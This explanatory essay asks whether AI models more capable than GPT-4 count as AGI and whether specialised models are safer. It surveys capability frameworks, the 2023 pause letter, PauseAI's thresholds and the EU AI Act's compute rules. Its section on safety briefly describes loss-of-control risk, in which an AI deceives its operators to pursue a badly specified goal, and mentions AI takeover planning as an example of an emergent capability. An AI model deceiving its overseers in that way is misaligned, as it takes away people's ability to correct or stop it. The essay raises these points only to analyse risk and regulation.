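# AI models more capable than GPT-4, artificial general intelligence, and the safety case for specialised models

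## What "more capable", "general" and "autonomous" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Specialised, or narrow, AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. Two disputes now depend on what the term means. The first is whether a general-purpose model, which can do many unrelated kinds of task without being rebuilt for each, must count as AGI once it surpasses GPT-4. The second is whether specialised models are safer than general ones, especially general ones that act on their own.

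GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. It takes in text and images and produces text, and the same model could draft a letter, fix a program, translate a contract or answer a question about medicine. Newer models overtook it long ago, but it is still a common point of comparison, largely because an open letter, also from March 2023, asked laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful.

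A model of this kind starts as a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token would have had a higher probability. This stage, called pre-training, partly explains the model's breadth, because a model predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook better if it has picked up some chemistry. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For GPT-4, OpenAI used human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the model's exam results mainly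 to pre-training, since the model did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after the feedback stage.

GPT-4's results were very uneven. OpenAI gave it exams written for people, without training it specifically for them. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, up from around the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and at about the 99th on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, its rating was below the 5th percentile. It also invented facts, made reasoning errors and did not learn from experience.

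### Three properties

Discussions of "more powerful" AI tend to conflate performance, generality and autonomy. Performance is how well a system does a task. Generality is how many kinds of task it covers, and autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out steps without a person approving them. Five familiar systems differ considerably in these three properties.

| System | Performance | Generality | Autonomy |
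|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Beats any person at arithmetic | One task | None: a person keys in each operation |
| Chess engine | Beats any human player | One game | Picks its own moves once a person starts the game |
| Self-driving car | Good enough to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel | Driving and navigation | High, within the conditions it can handle |
| GPT-4 | From the top tenth to the bottom twentieth of people, depending on the test | Many unrelated tasks | Low: it answers when a person asks |
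| Computer-using agent | Uneven, like the model inside it | Many unrelated tasks, including operating software | Carries out long series of actions, with a person deciding the critical points |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on autonomy and generality. The autonomy scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, to A.5, where nobody oversees it. The generality scale runs from G.0 to G.5, which covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A Waymo robotaxi (A.4, G.2) is more autonomous but less general than either ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 (A.2, G.3) or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as control of a web browser (A.3, G.3). The step from chatbot to agent therefore raises autonomy but not generality.

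Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go and the closest system on their list to a chess engine, an autonomy grade of A.3, the same as an AI that can operate a computer. The autonomy grade doesn't account for what a system's actions can affect. They grade that separately as "efficacy". AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy because its moves change only a simulated board, while Claude with tools gets E.3.

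Autonomy also depends on the set-up around a model. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or operate a browser, but only the second set-up makes it an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. They concede the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then varies with the software around it.

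### The "Levels of AGI" grid

The best-known attempt to distinguish these properties also comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out a grid called "Levels of AGI", with rows for performance and columns for generality.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | (no rating) | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
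| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None (this cell is superintelligence) |

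"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so only fluent writers of English count when the task is writing English. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Its level is the minimum it reaches on most of those tasks. Morris and colleagues thought the language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Under this rule, they rated the models "Emerging AGI", the first level.

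Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from "no AI" through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose lower ones. A car that could drive itself anywhere would be a Level 4 or 5 narrow system, but its owner might still drive it for pleasure or when bad weather blocks the sensors. OpenAI's charter instead includes autonomy in the definition, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

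The placements are judgments. Morris and colleagues call them approximate, propose no benchmark that would settle them, and don't specify what share of tasks a system has to pass. The generality axis is also crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the axis has only two positions, which puts a pocket calculator and a self-driving car in the same column. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that no set procedure governs how the levels or the choice of tests may change, and that those decisions remain tied to the laboratory that drew up the grid.

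Morris and colleagues have since revised the paper, renaming Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", and listing no general systems above the Emerging level. Todd's 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* argues that AGI had not arrived and cites the revision as one sign of this. The revision is weaker evidence than it looks, because it still dates its assessment of language models to September 2023 and still names the models of that year. Todd's own reasons are stronger. The systems of early 2026 struggled with projects lasting more than a couple of days and with learning from long experience. Others have since claimed that newer models qualify as AGI.

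### A comparison and a threshold

"More capable than GPT-4" is a comparison, while "AGI" names a threshold. Suppose capability were a single number, with GPT-4 at *g* and the threshold for AGI at *t*. If *t* is at or below *g*, then GPT-4 and every model above it are AGI. If *t* is above *g*, then a model at the midpoint, (*g* + *t*)/2, is more capable than GPT-4 but is not AGI. Inferring that a model is AGI because it is more capable than GPT-4 therefore requires assuming that GPT-4 was already AGI.

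Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality is the property that counts, and that the leading language models, including GPT-4, had it and so were already AGI. Morris and colleagues reply that performance must be measured as well as breadth, because a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in a useful sense. They also show how far apart the proposed thresholds are, placing Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1 on their grid, Legg's (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can) at Level 2, and the one in OpenAI's charter at Level 4. A model could therefore improve considerably on GPT-4, remain at Level 1, and be AGI only by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition.

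Fletcher and Khan (2026) write in *Pathways to AGI* that "there is no agreed definition" of AGI. They compare the versions that companies use: Microsoft's requires human performance at "all tasks", Google's at "most cognitive tasks" and OpenAI's at most economically valuable work. None of these definitions specifies whether the human is the best one, an average one or one picked at random. Even proposals from the same laboratory differ on whom to compare systems with. The Levels grid uses people skilled at each task, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is a much lower bar for most specialist work. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to treat AGI as a moment in time. On that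 view, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether a particular model has reached AGI.

Capability is of course not a single number. Take three abilities and some invented scores, where 50 is the level of the median skilled adult:

| | Writing | Coding | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Model A | 65 | 45 | 25 | 45 |
| Model B | 55 | 95 | 15 | 55 |
| Model C | 10 | 90 | 5 | 35 |

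Model A beats GPT-4 on every ability. Model B beats it on average but is worse at writing and planning, and Model C beats it only at coding. Each could truthfully be called "more capable than GPT-4" in some sense. If AGI requires a score of 50 on every ability, none of them qualifies. If it requires an average of 50, Model B qualifies, although it plans worse than GPT-4, and Model A, the only one that beats GPT-4 on every ability, does not.

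Real models behave like this too. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of OpenAI's exams, yet on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, it scored 30 out of 150 against GPT-3.5's 36. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this unevenness, which researchers call jaggedness. For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, capping the result so that one vastly superhuman score cannot dominate the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles. The average of the two, about +0.49, is somewhat above human level and hides the fact that the model was far better than people at one task and clearly worse at the other. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the scores, which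 measures their spread. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 with Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the newer model had caught up on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and the paper presents the calculation as an illustration of the method.

Averages can also mislead users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model with excellent average accuracy may still be hard to work with if nobody can predict which requests it will get wrong. To judge AGI, Burnell and colleagues replace the single score with a capability profile, which lists a system's results side by side for ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. They hold that a system lacks human generality if it lags behind humans in even one of them. Beating GPT-4 on nine of the ten, by any margin, would therefore not be enough to show generality.

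### What "safer" can mean

The second dispute, over whether specialised models are safer than general ones, is also ambiguous, because "safer" can refer to accidents, misuse or loss of human control. In an accident, a system does harm that nobody intended. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm. In a loss of control, a system pursues some goal of its own and people can no longer correct or stop it.

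Making a system narrow does little by itself to prevent accidents. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, an opinion piece by a computer scientist in Communications of the ACM, recalls that a moonrise and a flock of geese have each set off missile early-warning systems. Those systems did only one job, and catastrophe was prevented by a person who could call off the response. The piece's author was among the scientists who opposed the American "Star Wars" missile-defence plan of 1983 because it would have left no time for a person to intervene. The danger there came from autonomy and from the weapons connected to the system.

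In the Levels grid, Morris and colleagues expect the risks from all narrow systems, and from general systems below Expert, to come mostly from what people do with them. They associate the worry about loss of control, where an AI might deceive its operators to pursue a badly specified goal, mainly with the two highest general levels. The jaggedness paper similarly argues that a specialist without the breadth to carry out a plan across several domains still needs people to fill the gaps, and so "arguably" poses less risk of loss of control than an evenly capable agent. It also warns that superhuman skill in one domain without common sense could raise the risk of both misuse and accidents. Both claims are based on reasoning about how such systems would behave, and the paper calls for experiments on how jaggedness relates to harm in practice.

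## Rules that single out powerful general models: the 2023 pause letter, PauseAI and the EU AI Act

Some campaigners and lawmakers want to restrict the most powerful general models while leaving most other AI alone, so they have to specify which models they mean. Three well-known attempts are a 2023 open letter, a treaty proposal by the campaign group PauseAI and the European Union's AI Act. None uses AGI as the dividing line.

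### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

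The letter called for research to continue on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and reliable, and explicitly did not seek "a pause on AI development in general". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, added that products already on the market could stay there and that very few organisations could train the models in question.

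The letter mentions AGI only once in its main text, where it cites an OpenAI statement on the subject. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to create new models. The signatories agreed and added, "That point is now."

The term also appears in a footnote, in the title of the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had experimented with an early version of GPT-4 and argued that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI. The letter cites their paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 to support the weaker claim that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

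The FAQs distinguish such systems from AGI. The institute described the systems of the time as "quite general" and used AGI for more powerful systems that would compete with "humanity's best at almost any task". This demanding definition falls near the top of the "Levels of AGI" grid. The institute thought AGI was achievable and might come sooner than many expected, but it did not claim that the next model after GPT-4 would qualify.

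The letter named GPT-4 because it was the most capable model available. "More powerful than GPT-4" meant the next generation of models, whatever their abilities, and a similar letter written two years earlier would presumably have named GPT-3. The Future of Life Institute's later campaigning fits this reading. In September 2025, when GPT-4 was no longer at the frontier, the institute published a statement that named no model and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

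The letter did not explain how to tell whether a model still in training would be more powerful than GPT-4. The FAQs say that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but the institute did not propose a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME, he argued that the important thresholds lie where AI becomes smarter than humans, that they may not be obvious, and that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen when. If he is right, a threshold based on computation might keep developers away from the danger, but nobody would know how large the safety margin was.

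### PauseAI's three conditions

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) did give numbers. The version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024 would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety could be guaranteed. It counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic;
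- its developers or regulators can expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

PauseAI wants a treaty signed by all members of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would also have to approve smaller training runs above a threshold such as a billion parameters. Unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, this one would have no fixed term. It would last until there was broad agreement that developers knew how to build such systems safely and under democratic control, which PauseAI accepts may never happen.

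The first two conditions are easier to check than the third, but they are only loosely tied to GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute from its technical report, so PauseAI could not have taken either figure from it. The third condition is closest to the ordinary meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4", but it doesn't specify which capabilities count, or whether a model that is better at coding and worse at writing would qualify.

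PauseAI says it is not targeting narrow systems, "like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer", but it chose not to define "narrow" or "general". The current text of PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* gives the technical reason that a sufficiently powerful narrow model might pick up dangerous abilities as it gets better at its one task. For example, an image generator might learn to produce pictures of working computer code, and a video generator might make a film about an AI planning a successful takeover. PauseAI points out that ChatGPT's underlying model gained much of its breadth this way, from the single task of predicting the next word.

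A preview copy of the same PauseAI page gives a different reason: developers would have strong incentives to stretch the definition of "narrow". This objection would hold even if narrow models never generalised. A company facing a ban on general models could describe its product as a coding specialist, and a regulator would then have to find out everything else the product could do.

Without a definition, narrow models avoid the restrictions mainly by being small. PauseAI observes that virtually all of them are far below its limits. That works for today's cancer classifiers, but larger narrow models could be covered. The proposal restricts "general AI systems" but then applies its three conditions to "all AI models". Read literally, a medical-imaging model with two trillion parameters would meet the first condition, even though the group says it does not want to restrict such systems. PauseAI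 could defend that result, since it worries that a very powerful narrow model may not stay narrow.

### What EU law means by "general-purpose"

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different products. The definition includes no comparison with humans and no test for "significant generality", and the Commission considers it unfeasible to list every ability a model would need.

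Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Language matters most because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because their output can be so varied. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

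For many language models, training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in training. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for a model with about a billion parameters and a large amount of data. Its own examples show that size alone is a poor guide. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the line. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters but 36 trillion tokens comes to about 1.3 × 10^23, just over it.

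The compute threshold is only a guide to whether a model is general-purpose, and the model's actual abilities can override it in either direction. Most of the Commission's examples are models that used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but still do not count as general-purpose.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicative criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
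| Language model that does few tasks well | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Music from text prompts, including lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

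The Commission excludes the chess and weather models because they do not produce language, or images or video from text. The transcription and music models pass that test, but the Commission excludes them because they perform a narrow range of tasks. EU law therefore treats specialised models differently from how PauseAI does. A narrow model stays outside this part of the Act however much computation it uses, but someone has to judge whether it is narrow.

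That judgment could be based on tests of ability instead. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal and technical definitions, describes a 2025 framework by Burden and colleagues that would assess models on four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Such a test would come closer to measuring generality, but it takes more work than estimating compute, and the Commission wanted a measure that even small developers could check easily.

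The threshold for the EU's category is far below AGI. A language model with a billion parameters can qualify, so being in the category doesn't show whether a model matches humans.

### The systemic-risk threshold

A second threshold in the Act singles out the most powerful general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI uses the same number but would forbid training above it unless safety could be guaranteed. The Act allows the training but requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

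A developer whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can challenge the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise as the technology improves. The developer can therefore try to show that its model is no longer among the most advanced. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold.

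Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and require developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How the lines have aged

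By 2025, good models no longer needed 10^25 FLOP. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate the training compute of two models they describe as near the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both figures are at most half the limit that PauseAI and the EU share. gpt-oss-120B also has roughly 120 billion parameters, about an eighth of PauseAI's size limit. PauseAI's proposal could restrict it only under the third condition, if its capabilities were shown to exceed GPT-4's.

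Much smaller models have also passed GPT-4 on the usual tests. *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Such a card has room for tens of billions of parameters at most. Epoch AI measured the gap on several benchmarks, including GPQA, an exam of very hard science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023. If the same lag applied then, models for home computers reached its level in about 2024, and by 2025 they were comparable with models that had already overtaken it. The comparison covers only what those benchmarks test, and a small model may match a large one on exams but know fewer obscure facts or cope worse with long tasks.

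As a result, PauseAI's three conditions would now restrict different models. A small model of 2025 could exceed GPT-4 while staying far below the limits on size and compute. Applied strictly, the capability condition would restrict the training of new models that people can run at home, while the other two would allow models much better than GPT-4. PauseAI foresaw part of this problem. It included the capability condition to catch small but dangerous models, and it warned that potentially superintelligent AI might eventually cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It therefore suggested considering limits on publishing efficient algorithms and on improving hardware, which would affect many more people than the handful of laboratories the 2023 letter was aimed at.

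The price of using AI has fallen even more visibly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold decline according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the average fall at 47% a quarter. After a year, the price is therefore 0.53^4, or about 0.08, of what it was, which gives the 13-fold figure.

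Other estimates also show declines, but the rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual declines of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a 24.5-fold decline on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on a second.

These are also prices for running a model, whereas the legal thresholds count the operations used to train it. Cheaper chips or more competition could lower the price of an answer without changing the training compute. The price data therefore show that a given level of ability spreads quickly once it exists, but not, by themselves, how much less training it takes.

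Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. These included some models that advanced the frontier. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the claim covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones could have used more.

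Nesov's correction limits what the figure proves, and so does the EU's lower threshold. A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may still have used more than 10^25, so Anthropic's statement does not show that its models fall outside the EU's presumption. It does show that a large advance beyond GPT-4 did not require exceeding the thresholds by a similarly large amount.

A fixed compute threshold weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *k* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *C* allows abilities that would originally have required *C* × *k*^*t*. If *k* were 3, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would, after three years, permit abilities that once took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The real factor is uncertain and differs between abilities, but any value above 1 weakens the threshold.

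The count may also omit some of the compute behind a model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which is often much cheaper than developing the same skill from scratch. The European Commission tells developers to count the computation used to generate private training data, but lets them leave out the computation used to train the larger "parent" model. A small model can thus benefit from a training run above the threshold while its own total stays below it. Training compute also excludes the extra computation that a reasoning model such as o3 performs while answering.

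### Why regulators still count compute

Regulators can find out a model's training compute before training starts, but they can't test its capabilities until it exists, and by then the developer has already built what the rule was meant to prevent. PauseAI admits that its third condition is "tricky" to enforce for this reason.

Developers can, by contrast, estimate compute before training. A developer who intends to train on 15 trillion tokens can work out from the Commission's formula that a model with about 111 billion parameters will reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The Commission expects developers to make an estimate before the main training run and accepts a margin of error of 30%. A developer whose estimate meets the threshold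 must notify the Commission within two weeks, and one whose estimate falls short must keep tracking compute during later training.

Inspectors can also look for the machines. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. These chips are much harder to hide than software. But this advantage lasts only while dangerous models need large clusters, and falling compute requirements put that in doubt.

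Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept the problem and propose much stricter rules. They would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. They would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Their proposed agreement would restrict some AI research too, because better algorithms would make models more capable even with the same compute. They set the training limit low because, they concede, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. The drawback is that the rules would cover far more than a few giant training runs, and would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

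Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pre-training loss, a measure that falls between compute and capability. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss can also be expressed as "perplexity", which is 10 for a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten. Better models have lower values of both. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. Because loss reflects what a model has learned, it would capture improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses.

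Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ considerably in what they can do. Developers can forecast loss before a run but can measure it only once training has begun, so an outside regulator would need access to the laboratory's results as well as a count of its chips.

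None of these figures measures autonomy, which depends partly on the set-up around a model. Other proposals would bar only systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once.

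## Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 against a well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how close a model is to human ability, which training compute does not show. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, each worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57.

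### The ten abilities

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human cognitive abilities based on more than a century of test results. Psychologists gave people many tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which results rise and fall together. For instance, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, which suggests that those tests draw on a common ability. The theory has three levels: dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering a list of words, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Kevin McGrew, who helped combine the earlier theories into this one, is among the paper's 33 authors.

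| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, composing and correcting text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and manipulating it | 2 | 4 |
| Memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
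| Memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Understanding and producing speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has parts that are scored separately. Reasoning, for example, is worth ten points: two for deduction, four for induction (working out a rule from examples), two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 scored seven, with full marks for deduction, understanding others and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

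Many of the sample questions are easy for people. One asks whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in the can she is buying are mouldy. Another tests memory storage by asking for an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and people grade the models by hand. This makes the score harder to inflate, because a company can train its model on a published test more easily than on every possible version of a task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the drawback that two graders may reach different totals.

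One of GPT-4's zeros is debatable. The paper says that GPT-4 could not perceive images, but OpenAI's technical report describes a model that accepts them. The zero fits a text-only version of GPT-4, but a version with image input would presumably have scored a few points higher.

The GPT-4 and GPT-5 profiles are a counterexample to the claim that a model more capable than GPT-4 must be AGI. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so it is more capable however the abilities are weighted, yet it is still 43 points short of the threshold. The result doesn't depend on setting the threshold at exactly 100, since GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage and almost any adult can remember something from yesterday. Under a different definition of AGI, the counterexample could fail. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig already counted GPT-4 as AGI and would count GPT-5 too.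 A low total also doesn't guarantee safety, as the paper lists dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI.

These results are from 2025, and in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its AI scores from the same source. Some industry leaders have since declared that AGI has arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that nobody had directly tested that model on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

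### What scaling predicts

Scaling means training larger models on more data, with more compute. Its effect on a model's average error is remarkably regular. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI used the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*.

Here *L* is the loss, or average error in predicting the next token, and *C* is the training compute. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the curve to existing models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows, and *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

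Such a forecast doesn't show which predictions will improve. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 2.00, of which *c* accounts for 1.60, and *b* is −0.1. Ten times the compute multiplies the other 0.40 by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, so the loss falls to about 1.92. The improvement of 0.08 could come from slightly better predictions of every token, or entirely from one token in a hundred, such as the answers to a certain kind of sum, if the probability the model gives the right answer rises from about 0.0003 to nearly 1. The average is the same in both cases, but the model has clearly learned to do something new only in the second.

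Developers can sometimes also forecast results on a particular test. OpenAI did so for part of a coding test but found other abilities hard to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found the capabilities of many AI systems to be highly correlated with pre-training compute. It is therefore reasonable to expect a larger model to be better at most of what smaller ones could already do to some extent, but this expectation does not extend to abilities that the smaller ones lack altogether.

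Memory storage is the clearest example. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that current models are "frozen" after training. Their parameters don't change during use, so nothing they pick up in a conversation lasts. A larger model trained the same way may know more at release, but it is just as frozen. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it remembers last week's conversation.

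Developers get around this with longer context windows. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a long one can hold a whole codebase or the record of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength covers for a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Web search similarly makes up for unreliable recall.

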